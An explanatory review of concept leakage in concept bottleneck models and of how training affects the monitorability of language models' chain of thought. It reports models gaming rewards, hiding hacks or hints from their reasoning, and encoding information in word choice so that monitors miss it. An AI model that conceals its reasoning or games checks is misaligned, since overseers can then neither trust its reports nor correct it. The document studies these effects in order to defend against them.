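Suppose a bird classifier has a concept head for black wings, and its users read any score above 0.5 as yes. The head gives crows a score of 0.71 and blackbirds a score of 0.74. Both birds have black wings, so both answers are correct. But the task network can use a threshold of 0.725 to distinguish the species. The second decimal encodes the species, just as the van's report could encode rain.

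This is concept leakage, in which the concept output carries information that helps with the task but isn't part of the concept's meaning. The code adds very little to the loss. With a squared report loss, giving both birds 0.725 produces an average loss of 0.0756, and splitting the scores adds only 0.000225. At a λ of 0.01, which Koh's team used for birds, that adds about two millionths to the total loss. If nothing else distinguishes the two species, the code reduces the task error on them from 50 per cent to zero. A larger λ pushes both scores towards 1, but the code works just as well at 0.96 and 0.99.

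A test of concept accuracy can't detect this code, because the test rounds each score to yes or no before comparing it with the label. A head that outputs only yes or no has much less room for a code. If it is right about every picture, it can't encode anything else without getting some of them wrong. But the labels constrain the head only on labelled pictures, so it could still give answers that suit the task on unlabelled pictures of an unfamiliar kind.

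Leakage can therefore occur even when accuracy is perfect. It can also occur without misreporting. If crows often stand in shadow, the network may be less sure about their wings, and 0.71 and 0.74 may reflect its real uncertainty, which then carries information about species. The scores are misreports if the network's evidence supports 0.99 for both birds and the task loss has pulled the scores away from that. One way to tell these cases apart is to train a second head on the same pictures without the task loss and see whether its scores differ.

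### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis using only one of the ten concepts at a time, with the same knee X-rays and λ as Koh's team. A task network that received the true value of the concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts, so their single score must have carried far more information than the concept it was named after.

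This is clear evidence of leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues don't report accuracy on individual concepts in these runs, so we can't tell whether it fell as well. They blamed the joint objective and suggested that independent training might be the only order that works as intended.

However, their sequential models also had a lower error than the true concept allowed, for nine of the ten concepts. The gaps were small, but those heads had never been trained on the task loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how this can happen. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right answer to both concept questions was always no. A task network given only the true concepts could do no better than 50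 per cent accuracy. Given the scores from a sequentially trained head, it reached 69 per cent.

The score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the head's boundary around 4s, so it varies with the shape of the digit. In this experiment the score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the pictures differed, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86 per cent of the time. Training did not reward the head for helping with the task, and its score leaked information about odd and even digits without misreporting whether a picture was a 4.

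The same team then used concepts with no meaning. Each one recorded which side of a random plane a picture fell on, with the picture's pixel values as its coordinates. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

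A network given the pictures themselves reached 99 per cent. So a long list of meaningless scores carries most of the information in a picture, and even a long list of meaningless yes/no answers carries much of it. Good performance through a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the named concepts.

Mahinpei's team also tested joint training and found something closer to misreporting. They generated three independent hidden numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had labelled outputs only for the signs of the first two. Those signs determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave a guess, so the best possible accuracy from those signs alone is 75 per cent. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent.

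It did so by encoding information about the third number in its two outputs. Each output ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 75 per cent of the time for the missing concept, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For their own concepts, the figures were 97 and 98 per cent. When the team added a third, unlabelled output, the first two rose above 99.9 per cent on their own concepts. So the network could report both signs almost perfectly, but it reported them less well when it also used those outputs for the third number.

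The spare output did not remove the leak. The two labelled outputs still ranked cases on the missing concept correctly 68 to 69 per cent of the time, and the spare output did not reliably learn that concept.

### Definitions and current measurements

Later work defines leakage with information theory. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain something is, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare the uncertainty about the answer y that remains after seeing the true concepts c with the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the scores ĉ:

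leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the bird example, knowing that the wings are black leaves crows and blackbirds equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure each concept separately. Their score for concept i is

[I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)

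where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They set negative values to zero, because a score that says less about the answer than the true concept does has simply been learned badly. A second measure compares pairs of concepts, to find out whether the score for one reveals more about another than the labels would.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose crows and blackbirds also differ in bill colour, and bill colour is on the list of concepts. The code in the wing score then adds no information beyond the full list of true concepts, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo's measure is zero. Parisini's measure still counts the code, because the wing score carries information about more than wings. Parisini's measure is the more useful warning for someone who reads the wing score by itself. Neither measure distinguishes a code from honest uncertainty, so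 both would count the scores for "is a 4" as leakage.

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that seemed equally good. In one pair, trained on computer-generated pictures of solid shapes, both models had a concept accuracy and a task accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then gave each model's task network the true concepts instead of the scores. One task network did as well as a network trained on the true concepts from the start. The other fell 67 percentage points short because it had learned to depend on whatever its scores contained beyond the concepts. The models differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second.

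A simpler experiment of theirs suggests misreporting as well as leakage. The correct answer to the task was yes if either of two concepts was present. A head trained without the task loss gave scores for the first concept that were mostly close to 0 or 1, as they should be. A jointly trained head with a λ of 1 had essentially the same accuracy, but its scores also varied with the second concept and with the answer. At a λ of 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answers than like the concept. The network could evidently recognise the concept, so the task loss is the most likely reason for the change.

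Raising λ reduced leakage in these experiments but never eliminated it, much as a heavier penalty only reduced the van's exaggeration. Above a λ of about 10, the models often failed to learn the task. Leaving concepts off the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a task network too simple for the problem increased it in 7 of 9. Leakage was also worse when the score could carry more extra information, for example when it could take any value instead of lying between 0 and 1.

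Some popular models give each concept a whole vector of numbers, which leaves even more room for other information. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier model of this kind that identified birds about equally well after its developers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts. They also found that stronger concept supervision moved more information about the other concepts into each vector. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a design that predicts each internal representation from its concept, as well as the concept from the representation, so training can discourage content that the concept doesn't account for.

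Another test for leakage uses irrelevant concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, sort a model's concepts from the least to the most related to the answer. They train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the answer better, they leak, and the test averages this gap over lists of every length. The team applied this and other measures to models that learn their concepts from a vision-language model instead of human labels, and found that a model's concept accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its concepts.

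In the harshest test, Park (2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*) shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a photograph of a whale might carry the labels of a bicycle, and retrained each model. The pictures show 100 kinds of object, so a model that relies on what its concepts mean should fall to 1 per cent accuracy. Models that passed only yes/no concepts to the task network fell to that level. A "label-free" model, which passes on 892 continuous scores, reached 65.3 per cent with the shuffled labels and 64.8 per cent with the correct ones.

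That leak is enormous, but it isn't misreporting. The label-free model learns its scores before it learns the task, so the task can't have distorted them. The leak seems to be the same effect as with Mahinpei's random planes, on a larger scale. Park also had to switch off a filter that normally discards concepts the model predicts badly. In ordinary use, that filter would have discarded every shuffled concept.

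Park's results for yes/no concepts are more encouraging because those models' heads were trained jointly with the task. Using yes/no values instead of probabilities also reduced accuracy only slightly. With all 112 bird concepts, the yes/no model identified 67.3 per cent of species, compared with 67.5 per cent for the model that used probabilities. On the 100 kinds of object, the figures were 38.0 and 39.3 per cent. An earlier paper, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), had reported that yes/no values gave the same protection in a smaller test. When the concepts were uninformative by design, a model that used scores remained highly accurate, while one that used yes/no values dropped to about 50 per cent.

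### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Yes/no concepts can make a model less accurate when the list leaves out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such gaps are normal, because labels are costly and developers can't foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a model can't identify reptiles reliably if its list has no entry for scales. On this view, developers should let the missing information through, as long as information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a person can edit. The paper calls this benign leakage.

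The main example identifies birds from only 22 concepts. A model with no leak was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while a second model with the same concepts plus 500 unlabelled outputs was right 73.3 per cent of the time. The second model's training also included an extra penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts were set to their true values. Its concept scores were almost as good as the first model's, ranking cases correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 93.9.

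Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the second model used the named concepts in the same way as the leak-free model. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five outputs with the largest weights were also in the leak-free model's top five. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5 on average. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that the named concepts still mattered. But comparing the top five weights leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy came with outputs that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its answers either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The paper accepts that leakage may make corrections fail when conditions change and help a model learn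 shortcuts.

For self-reports, it matters a great deal where the extra information goes. Dispatchers know that the report is incomplete if the van's policy receives "on time: 0.7" and a separate channel marked as unlabelled, but not if the van encodes rain in the second decimal of the 0.7. The argument supports a separate channel much better than a code inside a named concept. Developers would still have to check the named concepts for extra information, even if concept accuracy were nearly unchanged, because Mahinpei's team found that a spare output did not keep such information out of the labelled ones.

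### Heads inside agents

An agent is trained on reward instead of task labels, and its actions determine which situations the head is trained on. Zabounidis and colleagues trained robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The robots' concept head predicts whether an opponent is close enough to tag, which of three strategies the attackers are following, which attacker to pursue, and where the attackers are and which way they face. The training objective combines a reward-driven policy gradient term with the concept loss. The concept loss is not part of the reward, so the robots, unlike the parked van, gain no reward by steering the game into situations that are easy to describe.

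Zabounidis and colleagues report that these policies won often, trained more stably than ordinary ones, and had high concept accuracy. This is evidence that reward doesn't have to ruin a head, at least when an expert function can supply a correct label at every step. However, reward and labels shaped the head together from the first update, so there is no accuracy figure from before reward training to compare with the final one. The team also left a full analysis of interpretability for later work. High accuracy alone can't show whether the head leaked, and it could have, since positions and directions are continuous numbers that the policy receives in full.

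For the policies with a residual channel, the team tried to keep concept information out of that channel by removing correlations between its outputs and the concept outputs. But uncorrelated outputs can still carry information about each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero correlation, yet x determines x². Mahinpei's team had tested a similar method on a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's outputs passed the method's own checks for purity, but they could still predict any of three concepts from any of the outputs.

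Oguntola and colleagues also added a residual channel to their agents' belief head. They kept the reward from adjusting the beliefs, so training on the reward cannot directly put a code into them. The beliefs may still contain more information than their names suggest, as the scores for "is a 4" did, but that would be leakage from honest estimates.

Some language agents, such as ABBEL (December 2025) and Agent-BRACE (May 2026), act through written summaries of their beliefs, so the bottleneck is text. Text has far more room for a hidden code than a single score does. If a van's model writes "probably on time" when it is raining and "likely on time" when it is dry, dispatchers will read the same meaning both times, but the part of the model that chooses the road can use the wording to distinguish rain from dry weather. If training rewards the whole sequence, such codes will become more common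 whenever they improve the driving.

Reward can also favour a false summary. Suppose the van tends to linger at each stop. A summary that exaggerates the traffic would make it leave sooner and deliver more parcels on time, much as some people set their watches ten minutes fast. Whether this is a misreport depends on which part of the model is taken to hold the belief. The part that chooses when to leave acts on the exaggerated traffic, so the report matches the van's decisions. But the part that writes the summary had accurate traffic information and could have described it correctly. In a simulator, where the true traffic is known, developers could catch the exaggeration by comparing the accuracy of the summaries before and after reward training. This comparison would miss the choice between "probably" and "likely", because both words are accurate.

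## What happens to self-reports written in words?

Agents that act through written summaries of their beliefs are still unusual, but most strong language models write a chain of thought before they answer. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Unlike a confession, which comes after the answer, the chain of thought is therefore both a report that people can read and notes the model uses to write its answer.

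Because of this, a reward for the answer also trains the reasoning. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning, o for the output that follows, and π for the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. If developers reward only the output, a policy gradient changes each parameter θ in proportion to

R(o) × [∂ log π(z | x)/∂θ + ∂ log π(o | x, z)/∂θ]

The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more likely when a rewarded output follows it. The second makes that output more likely after the same reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a typical rule of this kind. It credits every token, in both the reasoning and the answer, with the amount by which the reward exceeded the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt.

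Models learn to reason well in this way. But the formula doesn't compare the reasoning with what the model is doing, so an accurate plan and a misleading one get the same credit if the same reward follows.

### Penalties that reach the reasoning

Grading written reasoning is the most direct way to distort it. Developers mostly try not to grade it, but several have done so by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut that the developers didn't intend. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

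The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

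If the solution features track the number of hacks exactly, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it left out rose from 11 to 46. Most of the 61 per cent drop would therefore come from the model using fewer telltale words, rather than from hacks it no longer mentioned. Anyone who measured hacking by counting those words would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen sharply.

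In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The omissions count as misreports because the model was rewarded for leaving out the hack, even if it never wrote anything false.

Anthropic disclosed a larger accident in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, the code included preference models, which predict which of two responses people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude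 Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the models' reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning. Paraphrasing would destroy a hidden code such as the van's choice between "probably" and "likely", so the model was evidently not relying on one in mathematics. But the test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase also leaves out whatever the original reasoning left out.

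The safety research organisation Redwood Research criticises the company's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It notes that an earlier error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. It argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8 per cent of episodes are faulty and the inspector recognises the fault, a sample of 100 misses it about once in 4,000 tries. The same sample would catch the smaller error at most one time in a hundred, so Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

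The problem continued in later models. According to a summary by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to reduce this to below 0.1 per cent.

OpenAI found similar errors in May 2026, when it used a new automated system to check past training. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models as affected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

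Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders with access to the reasoning gave about the same rewards as graders without it, and that OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Redwood's reviewer says this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused.

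OpenAI's two checks could still have missed an effect on rare statements. The faulty grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model mentioned a goal its developers wouldn't want in one of every thousand of those, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 in every million training episodes would carry the penalty. That is too few for either check to detect, but over a very large training run the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3 per cent.

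The share of exposed episodes is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour that the reasoning described, and a small run was enough to change what the model wrote. At OpenAI, the reasoning seems to have hardly affected the grader's scores. Anthropic's case, with 8 per cent of episodes exposed, could resemble either one, depending on what the reward code did with the text.

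Redwood also suspects that these accidents aren't the main reason some models leave things out of their reasoning. It guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't separate thinking sharply from answering. If so, training that improves the answers would also change the reasoning.

### How a penalty on the answer spreads to the reasoning

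OpenAI proposed keeping reasoning monitorable by showing graders only the final output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) show in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this isn't enough. They call the problem feedback spillover and trace it to two terms in the policy gradient.

Suppose the reward is T(o) − C(o), where T is the reward for the task and C is a penalty for something that appears in the output. The penalty's part of the update is

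−C(o) × ∂ log π(z | x)/∂θ − C(o) × ∂ log π(o | x, z)/∂θ

The first term produces *conditional* spillover. Suppose a language model drives the van and sometimes leaves a parcel without getting the required signature. It then sends dispatchers a message, and loses a point if the message mentions a missing signature. The message mentions one 60 per cent of the time when the model's reasoning does, and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Reasoning that leaves the signature out therefore loses 0.2 points on average instead of 0.6. Training makes such reasoning more common, although no grader has read it, and the model may skip as many signatures as before.

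This pressure lasts only while the message depends on the reasoning. If the model learned never to mention signatures in its messages, regardless of what it had written in its reasoning, neither kind of reasoning would lose reward, and the first term would average zero.

The second term produces *parametric* spillover. This term adjusts only how the model writes outputs, but the model uses the same parameters to write its reasoning. A model that learns to make its messages look harmless may generalise and make all its text look harmless. A side head that shares layers with a policy has a similar problem.

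Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each term. "Mind & face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so that updates to the output model can't change the reasoning model. "Reward targeting" removes the term that credits the reasoning with the penalty C, but still credits it with the task reward T. This blocks the penalty's influence through sampled text, roughly as a stop-gradient blocks gradients inside a network. With either remedy alone, the penalty can still affect the reasoning through the other term. With both, the reasoning model trains on T alone, and the output model trains on T − C.

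The researchers tested the remedies in three environments and averaged each result over ten runs. In the first environment, Qwen3-8B had a reasoning puzzle and a computer terminal. It had to submit its answer to a Python script, and because the researchers had randomised the answer, the only reliable way to get it was to read the script's code. They penalised the model if its output contained the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script, or, in a second version, if a language model judged that the output talked about reading the code. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, so it must still have been reading the code, but its reasoning mentioned this less often. With both remedies, this spillover disappeared and the training reward stayed high.

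In the second environment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized if its output contained the derivative in expanded form. The model could avoid the expanded form by using the product rule. For (x + 1)²(x − 2)², the product rule leads to 2(x + 1)(x − 2)(2x − 1) without going through the expanded derivative, 4x³ − 6x² − 6x + 4. Before training, the model never used the product rule, even with worked examples in the prompt. The penalty removed the expanded form from the reasoning as well as the output. The two remedies together restored most of it in the reasoning, at the same training reward.

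In this second result, the penalised behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, so if the derivative is absent from the reasoning, the model has stopped writing it rather than hidden it. Drori and colleagues concede that the polynomial task shows a large change in how the model reasoned and is not an example of concealment. The result still matters because it shows that grading outputs can also change the reasoning.

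The third environment does show concealment. Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had randomised, so only a hint in the prompt, such as a remark about what a professor had said, revealed the answer. Training penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hint to answer but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Here, each remedy kept mentions of the hint in the reasoning but lowered the training reward, and using both together reduced the reward to almost zero.

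The two remedies worked together in two of three environments, only one of which involved concealment. The derivation is more general than the experiments, because both terms appear in any policy gradient that penalises the output of a model with shared parameters. But experiments on three small models can't show how large the effects would be in a given training run.

Drori and colleagues also say that only some kinds of reasoning are at risk. Their models left out steps that they didn't need to write down, or wrote an account that contradicted what they had evidently done. Earlier research found that the relevant steps tend to stay visible when a model can solve a task only by working through it in writing. Anthropic similarly claims, in deliberately weak terms, that Mythos Preview's written reasoning may omit important things, but that the model then probably can't use written steps to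 think about them, which limits how sophisticated that thinking can be.

### When two rewards conflict

In some earlier experiments, models whose reasoning was graded learned to leave things out of it, while in others the reasoning stayed readable under similar pressure. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, March 2026) offers a way to predict, before training starts, which will happen.

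Some researchers split the reward into a part that depends only on the reasoning and a part that depends only on the output. The reasoning reward shapes the text of the reasoning, since it determines which words score well. The output reward shapes the computation behind that text, because the model has to do whatever work produces a good output. The risk to monitorability depends on whether the same text can satisfy the reasoning reward and also describe the computation that the output reward requires.

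- The rewards are in conflict if no text can do both. If the van earns more by skipping signatures and loses points for mentioning this in its reasoning, then reasoning that scores well can't describe what the van is doing.
- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters is one example, because a model can describe a hack in capitals as clearly as in lower case.
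- They are aligned if text that scores well also makes the model do better work. A reward for logically sound steps can do this, since sound steps tend to lead to correct answers.

The team trained models against different pairs of rewards in two environments. In one, the model had to keep track of a series of coin flips, and in the other it had to write code containing a backdoor. In both, monitorability dropped under conflicting pairs and stayed high under the other two kinds. In the coin task, for example, a length penalty conflicted with the output reward because it led the model to abbreviate until readers could no longer tell what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as a sign that language models have a strong initial tendency to reason openly, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

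The framework was tested in only two environments, but it fits Google's accident well. The penalty discouraged mentions of hacking while the output reward evidently still rewarded hacks, so the two conflicted, and the share of unmentioned hacks rose. The framework is harder to apply to Anthropic's accident, because someone would have to work out what each affected environment rewarded in the reasoning.

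The framework assumes that an output reward affects only the computation, but in Drori's experiments it also spilled over into the reasoning text. One could extend the framework by treating a penalty on the output as a weaker penalty on the reasoning. The van's rewards would then conflict even if graders saw only its messages to dispatchers.

The framework also assumes that the model starts out reasoning openly in writing and that its answers depend on this reasoning. If they don't, the model can change what it does without changing what it writes.

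### A wrong reward on the answer alone

Yan and Hewitt studied training that did not penalise disclosure in either the reasoning or the output. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model with an output reward that matched the task's stated intent and another with an output reward that favoured something else.

- *Length.* The prompt sets a word limit. The correct reward is 1 for staying within it, and the wrong one is 1 for exceeding it.
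- *Judging.* The model divides one point of preference between two responses that people liked equally, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. The correct reward is highest for an even split, and the wrong one for giving 0.9 to Gemini.
- *Coding.* The correct reward is 1 for passing all ten tests. The wrong one is 1 for passing at least one test and failing at least one.

The experiments used three open-weight models, two from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, with results averaged over three training runs each. Models trained on the wrong rewards learned them thoroughly, violating the stated intent in at least 93 per cent of the length and judging cases and 59 to 67 per cent of the coding cases. Models trained on the correct rewards violated it in none of the length and judging cases and 11 to 15 per cent of the coding cases.

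A separate language model then acted as a monitor. It read the intent, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and predicted whether the model was pursuing the intent. On average, it flagged 18 per cent of the violating runs.

The models' reasoning mostly stayed on the subject of the prompt. On the length task, models reasoned about keeping within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the judging task, they rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which contain no useful information. A more capable monitor improved the results slightly on length and coding, but not on judging, where the reasoning contained no evidence.

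Yan and Hewitt also gave the reasoning from the length task to the original, untrained model and had it write the answer. It exceeded the limit about as often as when the reasoning openly stated the wrong reward. The reasoning contained long lists of topics to cover, which lead to long answers. This is as expected from the policy gradient, which reinforced the lists because rewarded answers followed them, but created no pressure to remove the remarks about keeping within the limit.

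These reports are wrong about what the model will do, but they fit the definition of a misreport less well than Google's omissions do, because the reward did not favour reasoning that predicted a short answer over reasoning that predicted a long one. Training changed the answers, but the reasoning's descriptions of them did not change to match. Someone reading the reasoning is misled in much the same way in both cases.

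The failure may have occurred because the prompt explicitly contradicted the reward. To test this, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. The monitor did worse on two of the three models and better on the third, which listed more topics in its reasoning and so indicated that a long answer was coming. The failure therefore doesn't require an explicit contradiction.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a KL penalty, models learned to hack while reasoning as though they were solving the problem properly. A KL penalty lowers a model's reward for departing from what an earlier version of it would have written. It may have kept the reasoning close to its original form while the task reward changed the answers.

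### Describing the reward to the model

Since the models mostly discussed what was in their prompts, Yan and Hewitt tried adding a description of the reward to the prompts. The developers in this scenario don't know that the reward is wrong, so the description has to come from the training data. After a first training run, Yan and Hewitt took the five prompts on which rewards varied most and gave another language model the outputs and their scores. That model generated eight descriptions of what the reward favours. They kept the one that raised an untrained model's reward most when added to the prompt.

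A second run then starts from the original model. The model sees the description of the reward in half its attempts at each prompt, but every update trains it as though the description had been absent. When the description is present, the model tends to discuss it and, at least at first, to score higher. The policy gradient therefore reinforces reasoning that describes the reward, and the model learns to describe it without being told what it is.

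The monitor now flagged 85 per cent of violating runs. To account for false alarms, Yan and Hewitt multiply the share of runs flagged in the model trained on the wrong reward by the share not flagged in the model trained on the correct reward. A perfect monitor would score 1. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

| Task | Violations, ordinary training | Violations, with description | Monitor's score, ordinary training | Monitor's score, with description |
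|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The method improves a model's reports much more than its behaviour. Afterwards, a model might write "We need to produce buggy solution" and then produce one. The violation rate fell sharply only for one model on the length task, from 100 to 45 per cent.

Judging improved least, partly because of false alarms. The correct reward for that task favours an even split whatever the quality of the responses, and the inferred description included this preference. Models trained on the correct reward repeated it in their reasoning, and the monitor treated it as a sign of a hidden aim. A stricter measure, which also counts flags on runs that didn't violate the intent as false alarms, rose only from 0.13 to 0.37 on average. Yan and Hewitt argue that this measure understates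 the gain on coding, where a model may try to fail some tests and accidentally fail all of them, which their definition doesn't count as a violation.

### Training reasoning to be informative

Another approach published in October 2026 needs no description of the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Let Y be the property that a monitor looks for, such as a skipped signature. Reading the reasoning can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy, compared with reading only the prompt, by at most

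√(2 × I(Y; z | x))

where I(Y; z | x) is the information, in natural units, that the reasoning adds about Y once the prompt is known. If the reasoning adds 0.005 units, the gain is at most ten percentage points.

Developers can't usually calculate this, because they don't know in advance which Y will matter. Anwar and colleagues instead reward information about the whole output. This total has two parts:

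I(o; z | x) = I(Y; z | x) + I(o; z | Y, x)

The second part is information about the output that is unrelated to Y. For example, the van's reasoning might show exactly which road it will take but nothing about signatures. A high total is therefore necessary for good monitoring but doesn't guarantee it.

The method estimates the total by sampling several chains of thought for the same prompt and comparing how likely each output is after its own chain with how likely it is on average across all the chains. If there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reasoning scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. Reasoning that fits any output equally well, such as "Output code", scores zero.

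Like Yan and Hewitt, Anwar and colleagues found that concealment can arise without pressure on the reasoning. They also trained models on a hackable reward that depended partly on a monitor's verdict on the reasoning. Adding the information reward prevented concealment and reduced hacking. The reasoning stayed about as easy to monitor as it did under a method that used the right answers about each hack, which developers wouldn't normally have.

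A second paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), turns this into a separate stage after other training. This stage concentrates on the least informative three quarters of the chains of thought and limits how far the model may change which outputs follow a given chain. Without that limit, a model could make its reasoning more informative by giving ordinary phrases private meanings, like the codes that leak through concept heads. The information reward updates only the reasoning, and the limit applies only to the output.

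The first test used the extra stage to repair reasoning that training had shortened. A language model rated how complete and readable GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, 200 steps of training for brevity lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The extra stage recovered 56 per cent of that loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss in rating.

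The second test started with a smaller Qwen model that had learned to hide coding hacks under pressure from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4 per cent of this model's hacks. After the extra stage, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent, and false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Without the limit on the output, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent, but false alarms reached 20.1 per cent and the model wrote fewer correct programs. Rewarding length alone raised detection to 3.9 per cent, so longer reasoning explains little of the gain.

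Reasoning can become more informative in two ways, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation and replacement. The van might start to write that it will skip the signature and then skip it (revelation), or write that it will get the signature and then get it (replacement). The training reward doesn't favour one over the other. Both make the reasoning a better guide to the output, but only revelation gives a more honest account of the same behaviour.

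The two methods' detection rates aren't comparable because the tasks, monitors and starting points differ. The methods also miss different violations. If a model violates the intent every time, as most of Yan and Hewitt's models did on length and judging, the prompt alone is enough to predict the violation. Stating the violation then doesn't help predict the output, so the information reward doesn't encourage the model to mention it. A description of the reward can still reveal such a violation if rewards varied enough in the first training run for another model to work out what was being rewarded.

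## When does an honest report earn more than a false one?

Instead of relying on a model's reasoning, developers can ask it for a verdict on its own or someone else's work and reward the verdict. Suppose an honest report earns r if the grader accepts it, which happens with probability p, and a false report earns b if the grader accepts it, which happens with probability q. Honesty then earns more on average if

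p × r > q × b

Suppose the van has damaged a parcel. A report of the damage earns 1 point if dispatchers accept the photograph that comes with it, which they do 80 per cent of the time. A report that the parcel is intact earns 0.9 points, and nobody checks it. Reporting the damage earns only 0.8 points on average, so the van does better to hide it. If the reward for an accepted damage report rose to 1.2 points, reporting the damage would earn 0.96 on average, more than the false report.

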